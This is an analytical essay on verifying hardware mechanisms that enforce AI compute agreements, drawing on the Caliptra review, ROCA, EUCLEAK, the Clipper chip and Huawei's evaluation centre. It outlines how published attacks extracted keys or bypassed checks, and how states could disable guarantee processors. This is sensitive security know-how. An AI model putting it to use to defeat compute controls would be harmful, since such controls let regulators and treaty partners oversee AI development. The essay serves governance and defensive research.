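Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra under S.A.F.E. in August and September 2023. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on it. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), the full report, is public and lists 26 findings: two rated high risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

One of the high-risk flaws could have let the surrounding chip get unauthorised firmware past Caliptra. The two share a hashing circuit, and a lock should prevent them from using it at the same time. But a gap in Caliptra's check of the lock meant it could read the circuit's result while the chip still held the lock. A malicious chip could supply the hash of a genuine firmware image while Caliptra loaded a different one. This would have been enough to remove a governance rule that depends on approved firmware. The other high-risk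 flaw could make a device answer an attestation request with a signature that did not match the key in its certificate.

The Caliptra team fixed 25 of the 26 findings and accepted the risk of the other, which was informational. The consultants found one of the 26 only when they returned in October to check the fixes. A defence against voltage disturbances was weaker than it looked because the compiled program ran two supposedly separate checks a fixed time apart, so an attacker who could disturb one check could predict when to disturb the other.

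The consultants also said they did not have time to examine all of the hundreds of blocks of code in Caliptra's firmware that switch off some of the Rust programming language's safety checks. They limited their review of the RTL to a brief look at the circuit that verifies signatures, where they found none of the usual mistakes. In the version they reviewed, another part of the chip loaded Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra had no way to measure that part, so an outsider who relied on Caliptra would also have had to trust the chipmaker's closed code.

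NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) identifies the reviewed version of Caliptra as 0.9, so its findings do not automatically apply to version 2.1. Caspia, which sells security tools, has since scanned more than 300,000 lines of Caliptra's RTL and counted ten critical items and over 50 high-priority ones, according to a post on SemiWiki. The count is only weak evidence of serious vulnerabilities in the hardware, because an automated tool's alerts are not confirmed flaws and Caspia had a product to promote.

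### ROCA: a recognisable pattern in the keys

An RSA key pair starts with two large secret primes, and the public key contains their product. Anyone who can recover the primes from the product has the private key. Finding large primes takes a small chip a long time, so Infineon's software used a shortcut. It tried only numbers of the form

p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is the product of many small primes and the chip chooses k and a at random. Such numbers are more likely to be prime, but they follow a pattern.

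For example, if M is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, an ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them. Every prime from Infineon's software therefore leaves one of those 12 remainders, and so does the product of any two such primes. With the much larger M in the real software, the pattern reveals enough about each prime for a known mathematical method to find the rest.

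Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) estimated in *ROCA* that cracking a 1,024-bit key would cost $40 to $80 in rented computing, and a 2,048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000. The attacker needs only the public key and can work without physical access to the chip. A public log of chip certificates helps auditors count chips, but it would also have given attackers a list of keys to crack.

The affected chips had certificates under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3, and Common Criteria certificates at level 5 or above. The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012. Ordinary tests would not have exposed it, because the random number generator was sound, the primes were prime and the keys worked. But an evaluator who looked for a pattern would have needed very few keys to find it, because the chance that ten ordinary public keys would all leave one of the 12 remainders is (12/48)¹⁰,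 or slightly less than one in a million.

Nemec and colleagues found the flaw by statistically analysing many keys from smart cards, without seeing the source code or taking apart a chip. Infineon said afterwards that BSI had certified the key-generation function and that nobody had discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. The evaluators may well have seen the shortcut in the code without recognising the danger.

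The researchers told Infineon in February 2017 and waited eight months before going public, by which time Microsoft, Google and several computer makers had released updates. Replacing the keys was harder, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards. Users could not rely on a product's certificate to tell whether it was affected, so the researchers advised them to generate a key on the device and test it.

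### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab described another flaw in Infineon's software. It concerned ECDSA, a common signature method that needs a new secret nonce k for each signature. The chip computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N,

where d is the private key, h is the hash of the message, r is a number that k determines and N is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

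d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N.

Infineon's software calculated k⁻¹ with a version of Euclid's algorithm in which the time each step takes depends on the numbers involved. To hide k, the software first multiplied it by a random mask. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, held a probe just above the chip, recorded its electromagnetic signals and reconstructed the masked number from the timing of the steps. Because the mask had only 32 bits, a computer could then try every possible value.

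Roche needed two years, with long breaks, to find the flaw and develop the attack. A smart card with a similar chip helped, because he could load keys he already knew onto it. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Copying a key from a YubiKey, a popular device for logging in to websites, then took a few minutes of measurements and about a day of computing. Roche thinks more engineering could cut the computing to under an hour. According to *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025), another laboratory later repeated the attack in two weeks with equipment it partly built itself.

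This type of attack matters particularly for a governance mechanism, because the owner has the chip and may want to copy its key to another machine. If a guarantee processor had the same flaw and each measurement took five minutes, one set of equipment could record the signals of 10,000 chips in about 35 days of continuous work. The owner would also have to get the probe close to each chip without setting off any tamper protection.

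Roche estimates that the vulnerable software went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, all at one of the two highest grades for resistance to attack. If each evaluation had even a 5 per cent independent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be less than 2 per cent (0.95⁸⁰). But the evaluations were probably far from independent, because laboratories use similar lists of known attacks and can reuse earlier results for unchanged parts of a product. Roche found no earlier attack of this kind on this version of Euclid's algorithm, which some experts had considered safe.

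That only partly excuses the failure. The variation in timing was visible in Roche's early measurements, and in 2019 researchers published TPM-Fail, an attack that used timing to extract ECDSA keys from other security chips, including a certified one. A laboratory could have flagged the variation as a risk before anyone knew how to exploit it.

The certifiers responded in an orderly way, but most chips already in use could not be repaired because nobody can update the affected software in them. Roche informed Infineon, BSI and ANSSI in April 2024, and by July Infineon had a working fix, which made the mask as long as the nonce. Infineon offered him a chip with the new software, but he declined because he could not check the fix properly without the source code, which the evaluation laboratories would see. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that BSI then issued three new certificates for security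 chips with updated software and was still analysing other products. The maker of the YubiKey had switched to its own software in May, but owners of older keys could only replace them or avoid ECDSA.

### The Clipper chip: a good cipher with a weak checksum

The Clipper chip, designed to give the government access to telephone calls, used a secret cipher called SKIPJACK that many people suspected had a hidden weakness. In 1993 NIST invited 11 outside experts to examine the cipher, but six declined. Reviewers had to obtain security clearances and report publicly without revealing how the cipher worked.

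The five who accepted, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), reported in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that they saw no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut for breaking the cipher. Outsiders could check this only after the government published SKIPJACK in June 1998. Within about a week, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had broken a version that left out three of its 320 XOR operations (*Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, 1998). This suggested a thin safety margin, but the reviewers' verdict has held up, since nobody has published a practical attack on the complete cipher.

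The weakness was in the Clipper chip's mechanism for government access. Each chip sent a 128-bit field containing the call's key in encrypted form, and the receiving chip would not work unless the field had a valid 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could try random fields until one passed. With only 65,536 possible checksums, this took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then encrypt with SKIPJACK, and the agencies would receive a field with no usable key.

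Brickell and colleagues knew that security depended on the whole system and extended their review beyond the cipher, but their published report was about the cipher. It addressed the fear of a backdoor, not the kind of attack Blaze found, which let users evade the rule the chip was supposed to enforce.

### Huawei: was the reviewed code in the product?

Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had much better access than the Clipper reviewers. It opened in 2010 to examine the company's equipment in British phone networks. Huawei owns and pays for the centre, but the staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves the programme of work. An oversight board chaired by the head of the NCSC, with a Huawei executive as deputy, reports every year, and Ernst & Young audits the centre's independence.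 The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year.

The staff could read Huawei's source code, but phone companies install compiled programs. To check that an installed program came from the code they had read, the centre had to rebuild it and compare the two versions. This works only if building the same code twice produces identical programs. If the build process adds dates or picks up different versions of components, the programs differ for harmless reasons, and a deliberate change could go unnoticed among the differences. The NCSC wanted the centre to make this comparison for every product version in use in Britain, according to the board's 2018 report, quoted by Commsrisk.

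Huawei's build process was not good enough. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, published in 2018, offered "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. A year later, the board had seen no material progress on these problems. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board annual report 2020* (2020) found limited progress and again gave only limited assurance.

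The centre had its first substantial success a decade after it opened. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei supplied eight product builds in 2020 whose source code the centre could link to the product, and promised to do the same for all official releases of its network products from December 2020. The board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

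None of this shows that Huawei hid anything. The NCSC said in 2019 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The internet activist John Gilmore considered the centre's findings typical of the whole industry (Gilmore 2020, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*). But the case shows how long it can take to match reviewed code to a finished product, even with a cooperative maker, cleared staff and a government that controls access to the market. Software is also easier to check than hardware, because anyone with both files can compare them without a microscope.

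US trade sanctions against Huawei in 2019 also covered the centre and reduced its output, so Huawei moved it into a separate company in 2020 to keep it going. The NCSC concluded that tighter American rules would make some future products too difficult to assess and advised phone companies to stop buying them. In July 2020 the British government ordered Huawei's removal from the country's 5G networks by 2027. The board also complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine.

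### The faults that never make the news

Defenders of certification can argue that this record is unfair, because the public hears only about the flaws that laboratories miss. When a laboratory finds a flaw before a product goes on sale, the maker fixes it quietly.

There is decent evidence that outside reviews find security flaws and lead to repairs. Laboratories found security flaws in almost half of 164 cryptographic modules during testing, according to figures NIST published in the early years of its FIPS programme. The S.A.F.E. review of Caliptra found two high-risk flaws, and both were repaired before the report came out. In 2018 the Huawei centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies, according to IT World Canada. In 2019 it found critical flaws in fixed-line network equipment, caused by particularly poor code, and Huawei rewrote part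 of the code. The oversight board confirmed that in 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported.

Roche recommends that people keep using a vulnerable certified device rather than switch to a product without a security chip. His attack needs physical access and skill, while a key in ordinary computer memory may be exposed to anyone who breaks in over the internet.

For Common Criteria, the reply is hard to test because the laboratories' findings are confidential. Even a long list of repairs would not show what share of flaws the evaluators catch. A scheme could estimate that share by hiding known flaws in some products and counting how many the laboratories find, but none of the three schemes publishes such a figure.

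Finding common mistakes also doesn't show that a review can stop a hostile maker. Most of the repaired flaws were accidents, and the companies wanted to know about them. A company that hides a function on purpose doesn't want it found, and under all three commercial schemes it chooses and pays the reviewer and has a large say in what the reviewer examines.

### Which of the five claims did the reviews cover?

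The reviews covered the five claims behind trust in a chip very unevenly.

| Review | Design | Silicon matches design | Keys unique and secret | Only genuine chips certified | Stays true in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, high levels | Source code and hardware design, against the maker's security target | Factory inspections and attacks on samples | Key generation and handling | Procedures at inspected sites | Resistance to attacks known at the time |
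| FIPS 140-3 | Cryptographic module only | No | Key generation and storage | No | Tamper protection at higher levels |
| S.A.F.E. | Firmware, and RTL in some reviews | No | Firmware that handles keys | No | Repeat reviews of new firmware; physical attacks in scope 3 |
| Clipper review, published report | The cipher | No | No | No | No |
| Huawei centre | Source code | Compiled software only | No | No | New products and versions each year |

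None of these reviews routinely included photographing a whole chip and comparing it with its layout. Common Criteria comes closest to covering all five claims, mainly because its inspectors visit factories, but they learn how a factory normally works, not what it does to a particular batch. The scheme also assumes that the maker is trying to protect its customers, and nobody checks whether the maker has kept a second endorsement key or left something out of the security target.

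Reviews of how an organisation creates and certifies keys can be cheap. Trail of Bits' *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026) describes a one-week examination of the scripts that an American non-profit uses to set up its HSMs. The reviewers found three problems. The most serious was that the scripts did not check thoroughly enough that a factory reset had worked, so someone could have left an unauthorised administrator key in the HSM before the ceremony began. A chipmaker could commission the same kind of review for its endorsement key without revealing anything about its chip designs.

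## Could rival states rely on the same chip?

In each of these reviews, a certification body, a large customer or the British government could refuse the product if the answers were poor. Two rival states have nobody in that role. Suppose they agree to limit how much computation either may use to train an AI model, and they put guarantee processors beside their AI chips to check compliance. State A hosts the foundry and state B owns the chips. B fears that A has planted a way to spy on its work or shut down its data centres. A fears that B will evade the limit, perhaps through a weakness that B's own engineers deliberately put in the design.

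*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes chips that log their activity for inspectors. Inspectors who distrust the designer should be able to check the design for backdoors, but Shavit leaves a full defence against supply-chain attacks to others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to establish that trust: publish the guarantee processor's design and scan random chips, build the processor from programmable chips, or buy it from several makers and compare the results.

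### Publishing the design and taking chips apart

If the design is public, each state can read it, draw its own random sample of chips and photograph them in its own laboratory, so neither has to trust the other's inspectors. Imaging still has weaknesses, such as cells that look alike, and it requires a layout that the foundry may show only to a committee.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that commercial security chips are a poor starting point because their makers are in a hurry and plan for weaker attackers. Very suspicious states may insist on a new design, with engineers from both sides justifying every choice to each other. A saboteur would have to defend a weak option against better ones to people looking for sabotage. Joint work matters most for the protective enclosure, because its resistance to drills and lasers is much harder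 to prove formally than the correctness of a circuit.

However, openness may weaken the enclosure. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold the only four devices with the top FIPS 140 rating, and neither company published much about how its devices detect intruders. Such secrecy is common because physical attack is generally easier than defence. If two states design an enclosure together, each is a potential attacker that knows where every sensor is.

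### Programmable chips

A foundry making a programmable chip (FPGA) cannot know where to put a Trojan unless its own state controls how the logic is arranged. The two states could therefore choose the arrangement with a jointly drawn random number. The chip's repeated blocks should also look alike under a microscope, so an inspector can look for tampering by comparing them with each other, without needing the foundry's layout. This comparison would not reveal a Trojan if the foundry altered all the blocks in the same way.

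The circuit that loads the configuration is fixed, however. A could build a loader that reports the agreed configuration but runs a different one, and B could try to load a configuration without the rule. To stop B, the loader has to reject any file without the right signature, so the rule again depends on a circuit that the foundry made. In 2020 Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar published an attack called Starbleed, which let them read and alter encrypted configurations on a widely used family of Xilinx FPGAs. The flaw was in the silicon, so no update could remove it. The Microsemi chip with the disputed backdoor was also an FPGA.

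FPGAs are also larger and slower than custom chips. In 2007 Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose found that ordinary logic takes up about 35 times as much area on an FPGA and runs three to four times slower. That may be acceptable for checking licences, but it is a serious drawback for rechecking an accelerator's work.

### Three makers and a vote

Safety-critical computers run the same program on several processors and compare the results to catch faults. The same method can catch a dishonest maker. Let n be the number of processors and k the number that must agree before the AI chip may run a computation. A dishonest group can approve a forbidden computation if it controls at least k processors. It can block an allowed one if it controls at least n − k + 1, because fewer than k honest processors remain to approve it.

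The percentages below assume that each processor has an independent 10 per cent chance of being controlled by an attacker, and that all the attackers work together.

| Arrangement | Dishonest processors needed to permit forbidden use | Dishonest processors needed to block permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| Two, both must agree | 2 (1%) | 1 (19%) |
| Three, two must agree | 2 (2.8%) | 2 (2.8%) |
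| Three, all must agree | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (27%) |
| Five, three must agree | 3 (0.9%) | 3 (0.9%) |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a version with two processors, one supplied by each bloc, in which the device locks if their outputs differ. This protects well against evasion, but A could do what B feared and stop B's chips at any time by making its own processor give a different output.

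If a third processor from country C is added and two votes are needed, A cannot shut down the chips alone and B cannot free them alone. A and B could collude to drop the rule, but that matters mainly to other countries that rely on it. The greater danger is that C colludes with one of them, because B and C could free B's chips, and A and C could shut them down. Both states would therefore depend on the processor's maker in C and have a strong motive to bribe or infiltrate it.

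The three makers also have to be independent in practice. If C's processor is made in A's foundry, A may control two votes. The same problem arises if two of the processors contain the same licensed block or were designed with the same software. If there were a 2 per cent chance that an attacker had subverted something all three share, the 2.8 per cent in the table would rise to about 4.7 per cent. Three separately written designs would share fewer flaws, but uncompromised processors might then give different results wherever the specification is unclear.

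Besides voting on permissions, the processors must split the signing key so that any two can sign together but none can sign alone. If each held the complete key, one dishonest maker could copy it and forge reports without a vote. The processors must also use the same random numbers, because if each chooses its own, their outputs will differ even when all three are honest.

Something must also count the votes, and anyone who can bypass that circuit can bypass all three processors. For a yes-or-no decision it can be tiny. If X, Y and Z are the three votes, the result is

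(X and Y) or (Y and Z) or (X and Z),

which takes only a handful of gates, few enough to build from separate parts that an inspector can test by hand. Comparing a whole stream of data takes much more circuitry. In either case the circuit needs an enclosure that both sides trust, and *International Security Applications* suggests nesting several enclosures from different blocs.

More suppliers also mean more ways to sabotage the device, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. On the same 10 per cent assumption, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of three processors is compromised. The other two can outvote a single compromised processor, but because they share a box, it could still short-circuit their power supply, jam the wires between them or set off the tamper alarm. Petrie and colleagues would keep tamper detection separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger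 it remotely. With several makers, each processor would also need its own protected power and wiring.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask whether there is any good reason not to use three FPGAs that vote. This looks sensible for simple decisions, since two FPGAs could outvote a third with a flawed loader. The main drawbacks are size and speed, because the device would need three copies of an already bulky circuit.

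### Would an older process help?

A guarantee processor can use an older manufacturing process than the AI chip. Older processes produce larger features, which are easier to photograph, and more countries have foundries that can run them. Foundries in Taiwan, China, Europe and the United States can all make chips at around 28 nanometres, whereas very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Finding three independent makers is therefore much more realistic with an older process.

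The more work the processor has to do, the newer its manufacturing process must be. Petrie and Aarne would like it to recheck one of a Blackwell chip's 192 main computing units, but say less could be workable. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, so a proportional share is about 1.1 billion. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre GPU fitted 8 billion transistors into 601 square millimetres. At that density the guarantee processor would cover about 80 square millimetres, and it would need to be larger to make up for its lower speed. One microscope working at 37 hours per square millimetre would take about four months to photograph 80 square millimetres. At 130 nanometres, the same circuit would need roughly 1,700 square millimetres, about twice the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one piece.

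A processor that only checks licences and signs reports could be far smaller, so an older manufacturing process suits it well. But because a chip made that way is easier to probe for its keys, A would have to rely more on the enclosure.

### How nuclear inspectors shared an instrument

Arms-control experts have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a nuclear weapon, but a detailed radiation measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The solution is an instrument with an information barrier, which takes the full measurement but shows only a green or red light. The inspector must trust that the host has not rigged the instrument to show green, and the host must trust that the instrument does not record or transmit the measurement.

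In the usual proposal, the rival states jointly design a device made from simple parts. The host then supplies several identical units, and the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. They cannot take home the unit that measured the weapon, because it may still contain secrets.

Suppose the host supplies ten units and has rigged one. The inspectors take five home to dismantle and use one of the other five. The rigged unit has a 50 per cent chance of being among those they dismantle and only a 10 per cent chance of being the one they use. Rigging more units doesn't help the host. The chance that the inspectors use a rigged unit and dismantle none is about 9 per cent if two are rigged and 5 per cent if three are. These odds hold only if the inspectors recognise a rigged unit when they take it apart.

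The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such instruments under their Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. At Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists showed Russian visitors an instrument that checked six properties of a real weapon component without displaying the underlying data. Russian engineers demonstrated their own instrument at Sarov in 2009. Britain and Norway reversed their roles in an exercise the same year, with Norway playing the nuclear state and Britain supplying the inspectors. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium and measured it with an information barrier they had developed together.

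These trials showed that an instrument can measure a secret object and reveal only an agreed answer, and that specialists from two countries can carry out the procedure together. They are weaker evidence that inspectors could find a well-hidden switch in the electronics, because none of them pitted skilled saboteurs against inspectors. No arms-control treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead.

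In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an instrument for verifying warheads around the 6502, a processor from 1975, to make the instrument's electronics easier to trust. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, and nobody in 1975 could have expected it to be used for this purpose. Many old copies are still in circulation, so each side can buy its own. A guarantee processor could not use the 6502, because the 6502 would be far too slow beside an AI chip.

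The analogy with the nuclear instrument also fails in other ways. The instrument works for a few hours with both teams in the room, and the inspectors see the light themselves, so it needs no secret key to convince someone far away. A guarantee processor does need one, and it also spends years in the owner's building and receives new firmware. Random choice protects the nuclear inspector because only one unit matters. A data centre uses all its devices, so if 1 per cent of 100,000 are rigged, the owner has 1,000 chips free of the rule.

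### Is evidence of tampering enough?

A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the keys or destroys the AI chip when someone opens it. Against states, Ansari would accept an enclosure that only leaves evidence of having been opened. The flexHEG researchers agree if the purpose is to verify what a chip has already done. Petrie and colleagues add that such evidence is useful only where inspectors can visit and the misuse doesn't need to be stopped immediately.

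They disagree with Ansari about rules that must still constrain a state after it changes its mind. Suppose a state leaves a treaty with 100,000 chips, and a technician needs an hour per chip to open the enclosure and disable the guarantee processor. Two hundred technicians working eight hours a day could do this to all the chips in about two months. Tamper evidence would only confirm that the state had left the treaty, which other countries would already know. If those countries need four months to respond, the state would have two months left to train a forbidden model. An enclosure that destroys the chip when opened could prevent this.

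Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to destroy the chip. Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, and makers could add them to existing designs. Antifuses are tiny links that connect permanently when a high voltage is applied. They could disable circuits all over the chip, but the maker would have to design them in from the start. A more experimental method is to burn the chip with nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat when it reacts.

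None of these methods helps if an attacker can open the enclosure without triggering its tamper response. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't estimate the cost per device. A state with 100,000 chips could ruin 1,000 while perfecting its technique and lose only 1 per cent of them.

Self-destruction also makes ordinary faults more expensive. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected stops. If nobody is allowed to open an enclosure, a fault that a technician can now repair in an hour may require replacing the whole device. A false alarm would destroy a working chip. A state may also refuse hardware that could destroy its own data centres, however well protected the trigger is. Ansari points out that the International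 Atomic Energy Agency works with its members' consent and cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely.

Tamper evidence is the more realistic standard for a first agreement. Petrie and Aarne think data centres could have a basic version within one to three years, using seals and cameras like those that monitor nuclear material. Attackers have apparently broken some Cold War seals, but it would be difficult to do this unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's chips. Ansari's argument does not address a state that openly leaves the agreement. Until someone shows that a self-disabling enclosure can withstand an attack by a state, a treaty has to rely on other countries responding before a former member can remove the controls on its chips.

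### Would any state accept a rival's foundry?

A sceptic could argue that verification is irrelevant because no government would let a rival manufacture the device used to police it. Beijing's reaction to the H20 supports this view, and that chip was not even meant to enforce a treaty. Ansari expects chip-importing countries to resist any mechanism that gives producing states more power over them.

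One option is to put the foundry under joint supervision. *International Security Applications* suggests locking the equipment so that it can make only the agreed design, unless a representative of an international body authorises a change. Each bloc would also have someone on site. TSMC would probably resist this in a factory that serves customers worldwide, but it might accept a separate production line for guarantee processors on an older process.

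Alternatively, A and B could build the enclosures for each other's chips. Each would want to make them as strong as possible, and a backdoor in an enclosure would be of little use if its maker never gets near the chip again. The same exchange would not work for guarantee processors, because A could hide a flaw in B's licensing system and use it to restrict B's chips.

Neither reply removes the danger of a shutdown circuit in the accelerator itself. B can avoid that danger by making its own accelerators, as China is trying to do. But A would then depend on B's foundry to put a guarantee processor in every chip and not to hold any chips back. The objection to relying on a rival's foundry therefore applies to both states.

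Rival states may not need to share a trusted chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors can later ask for the data behind any hash to be sent to a separate facility for checking. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

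The owner has to be sure that the device sends the inspectors nothing except hashes. A passive optical splitter, which diverts part of the light in a fibre without any electronics, gives the owner an identical copy of every message to check. The device also replaces certain arbitrary numbers in the network traffic, because the owner could hide information in them. The two sides choose the replacements with a coin-flip protocol. In a standard version, one side publishes a hash of its secret number, the other announces its own number, and the first then reveals its secret. They combine the two numbers, and neither can control the result.

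This design doesn't require trusting a chip from either side's foundry, but it does less than a guarantee processor. It can't stop or directly detect a forbidden computation, only detect the results leaving the building. Guards still have to make sure there are no hidden cables or radios. The facility that checks the data must also keep the owner's secrets from the inspectors, so part of the trust problem moves there.

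Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe further methods that do not need a trusted chip, including whistleblower programmes and sensors that measure a chip's activity from outside. They expect these to work for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but to miss small ones, which involve few potential whistleblowers and can fall within the sensors' margin of error. Network taps and mechanisms on the chips might be precise enough to catch those. Rival states could therefore check a limit on very large training runs without relying on the same chip, but would find it much harder to check a rule about every use of a dangerous model.

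## How would a full audit be organised, and how long would its result hold?

Enforcing a rule that covers every use of a dangerous model would require a mechanism on the chips, and someone would have to check all five claims the mechanism depends on. No existing certification scheme fully checks all five, but most of the methods exist, so a hypothetical example can give a rough idea of the work involved.

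A hypothetical company plans to make 100,000 AI accelerators and sell them for $30,000 each. It reserves about one square millimetre of each die for a governance block, which counts operations, stops the accelerator when its licence runs out and signs reports with a device key. A regulator has decided that 10,000 unrestricted chips would be a serious breach. The customers want to be sure that the block does nothing else.

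### From the specification to the data centre

Auditors have the best chance of getting the design changed before tape-out, when the designer sends the finished layout to the foundry, because a later correction usually means new masks and months of delay. The auditors begin by agreeing a specification with the company, the regulator and some of the customers, including a list of things the block must never do. If the block has 50,000 lines of RTL, one person reading 200 lines an hour needs 250 hours, or about seven weeks. Two teams can each read all of it independently. The auditors then prove the most important properties, such as that the device key cannot reach any port and that the accelerator cannot compute without a licence.

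The proof about licences also depends on circuits outside the block. The block's stop signal feeds into circuits that the company regards as trade secrets, and a single gate there could override it. The company therefore has to show the auditors every wire that crosses the block's boundary and the logic at the other end. Once the layout is final, the auditors check that it matches the netlist and publish the layout's hash, so that nobody can substitute a different reference later.

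When the foundry has listed all 100,000 chips, the inspectors use a public random number to pick 60 to destroy. Photographing the transistors in one block of a chip might take six days at the speed of a university laboratory. If the inspectors also photograph 15 layers of wiring on three of the chips, the job would take 630 days of microscope time, or a little over five months with four microscopes. Even if they notice an altered chip only half the time, checking 60 chips gives them a 95 per cent chance of catching a change to 10,000 of the 100,000. The chance drops to 26 per cent if the attacker changed only 1,000. The regulator could accept that chance, but a customer who fears a backdoor might not.

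The inspectors also need to know which wafer each chip came from. The industry standard SEMI E142 provides a way to record each chip's position on the wafer and in its package. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* reports that packaging and test contractors have been slow to adopt it because their profit margins are thin, though some now lose business because they haven't. Rejected chips need watching too. In the same article, a manager at the test-equipment company Teradyne recalls that parts that had failed a test at a previous employer still reached customers because somebody had picked them up and sold them.

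During provisioning, witnesses watch the creation of the endorsement key and approve the program that sets up each chip. Every finished chip then signs a fresh random number, and the auditors compare the number of certificates with the number of working chips.

The company will not want $3 billion worth of chips to sit in a warehouse for five months while a sample is examined under microscopes. The regulator could instead give each chip a provisional entry in the register that lapses after six months unless the sample passes. Customers could use the chips in the meantime at the risk of having to return them, but those with valuable secrets would do better to wait.

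| Claim | Evidence | Who needs access | Pass criterion | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The design does what its makers state and nothing more | Two separate readings of the RTL; formal proofs; checks from RTL to layout | Review teams, to the block and everything connected to it | Proof of every listed property; no serious finding left open | Harmful functions that no property covers |
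| The silicon matches the design | Pictures of 60 random chips, with the wiring on three; electrical tests on every chip | Inspectors, to the layout and finished chips | No unexplained difference | Changes to a few chips, to doping or elsewhere on the die |
| Keys are unique and secret | Review of the key generator; tests of its raw noise; hash of the set-up program | Witnesses in the factory; reviewers, to the generator's design | Each chip makes its own key after its test ports close | A rigged generator, or a copy that nobody noticed |
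| The maker certifies only genuine chips | Public log; production records; a live signature from every chip | Inspectors, to the production line and the signing HSMs | One certificate per working chip, with no allowance for error | An unrecorded wafer or a secret second endorsement key |
| All of this stays true in use | Signed challenges; seals; repeat inspections; review of updates | Inspectors, to data centres and new firmware | Every chip answers or the owner can account for it | New attacks, and tampering that leaves no mark |

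The auditors can prove that the accelerator as designed obeys the stop signal, but pictures of the block cannot show that the foundry built the rest of the chip as designed. The block takes up only about an eighth of one per cent of a die the size of an H100, so most of the silicon remains in doubt. Photographing one whole die with a fast industrial microscope would help detect a change made to every chip.

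A company may object far more to showing outsiders its design files than to the cost of an audit, which is probably not the main obstacle. The destroyed chips are worth $1.8 million. With four microscopes at $500,000 each and 30 specialists at $300,000 each for a year, the total would be about $13 million, or 0.4 per cent of the value of the batch. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would typically regard an extra 1 to 2 per cent on hardware costs as significant, or perhaps 5 per cent if regulations required it.

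### Who should run it?

| Auditor | Main advantage | Who might doubt a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that the maker pays | Experienced staff, and a maker willing to share files | Anyone who distrusts the maker |
| State agency | Cleared staff and the power to demand files | Foreign owners and rival states |
| Panel that several parties choose | Each party has someone it trusts in the room | Parties without a seat |
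| International body | A standing right to inspect in every member state | States outside it, or members who think it has fallen under a rival's influence |

A laboratory paid by the maker could start soonest, since existing schemes already work this way. This arrangement suits a customer who trusts the maker's intentions but worries about its mistakes.

State agencies have done much of the preparation for a full audit. In August 2026 the NSA and the US military's hardware laboratories published a catalogue of threats to custom chips, which sorts ways to compromise a chip into 18 categories and lists defences (Jamison 2026, *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*). The NSA's assurance reports will rate each threat by the access, technology and resources it requires, how much harm it could do, and how reliably an attacker could direct it. Auditors in any country could use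 that scheme, but China would hardly accept the NSA's word that an American chip has no backdoor, and the US would be just as sceptical of a Chinese agency's report.

A panel of the maker's government, the main customers' governments and some independent laboratories comes closest to addressing both fears. No member must have a veto, because a rival could use it to delay a product and extract a concession. Instead of voting, each member could publish its own signed finding on each of the five claims, and each buyer or regulator could decide whose findings it requires.

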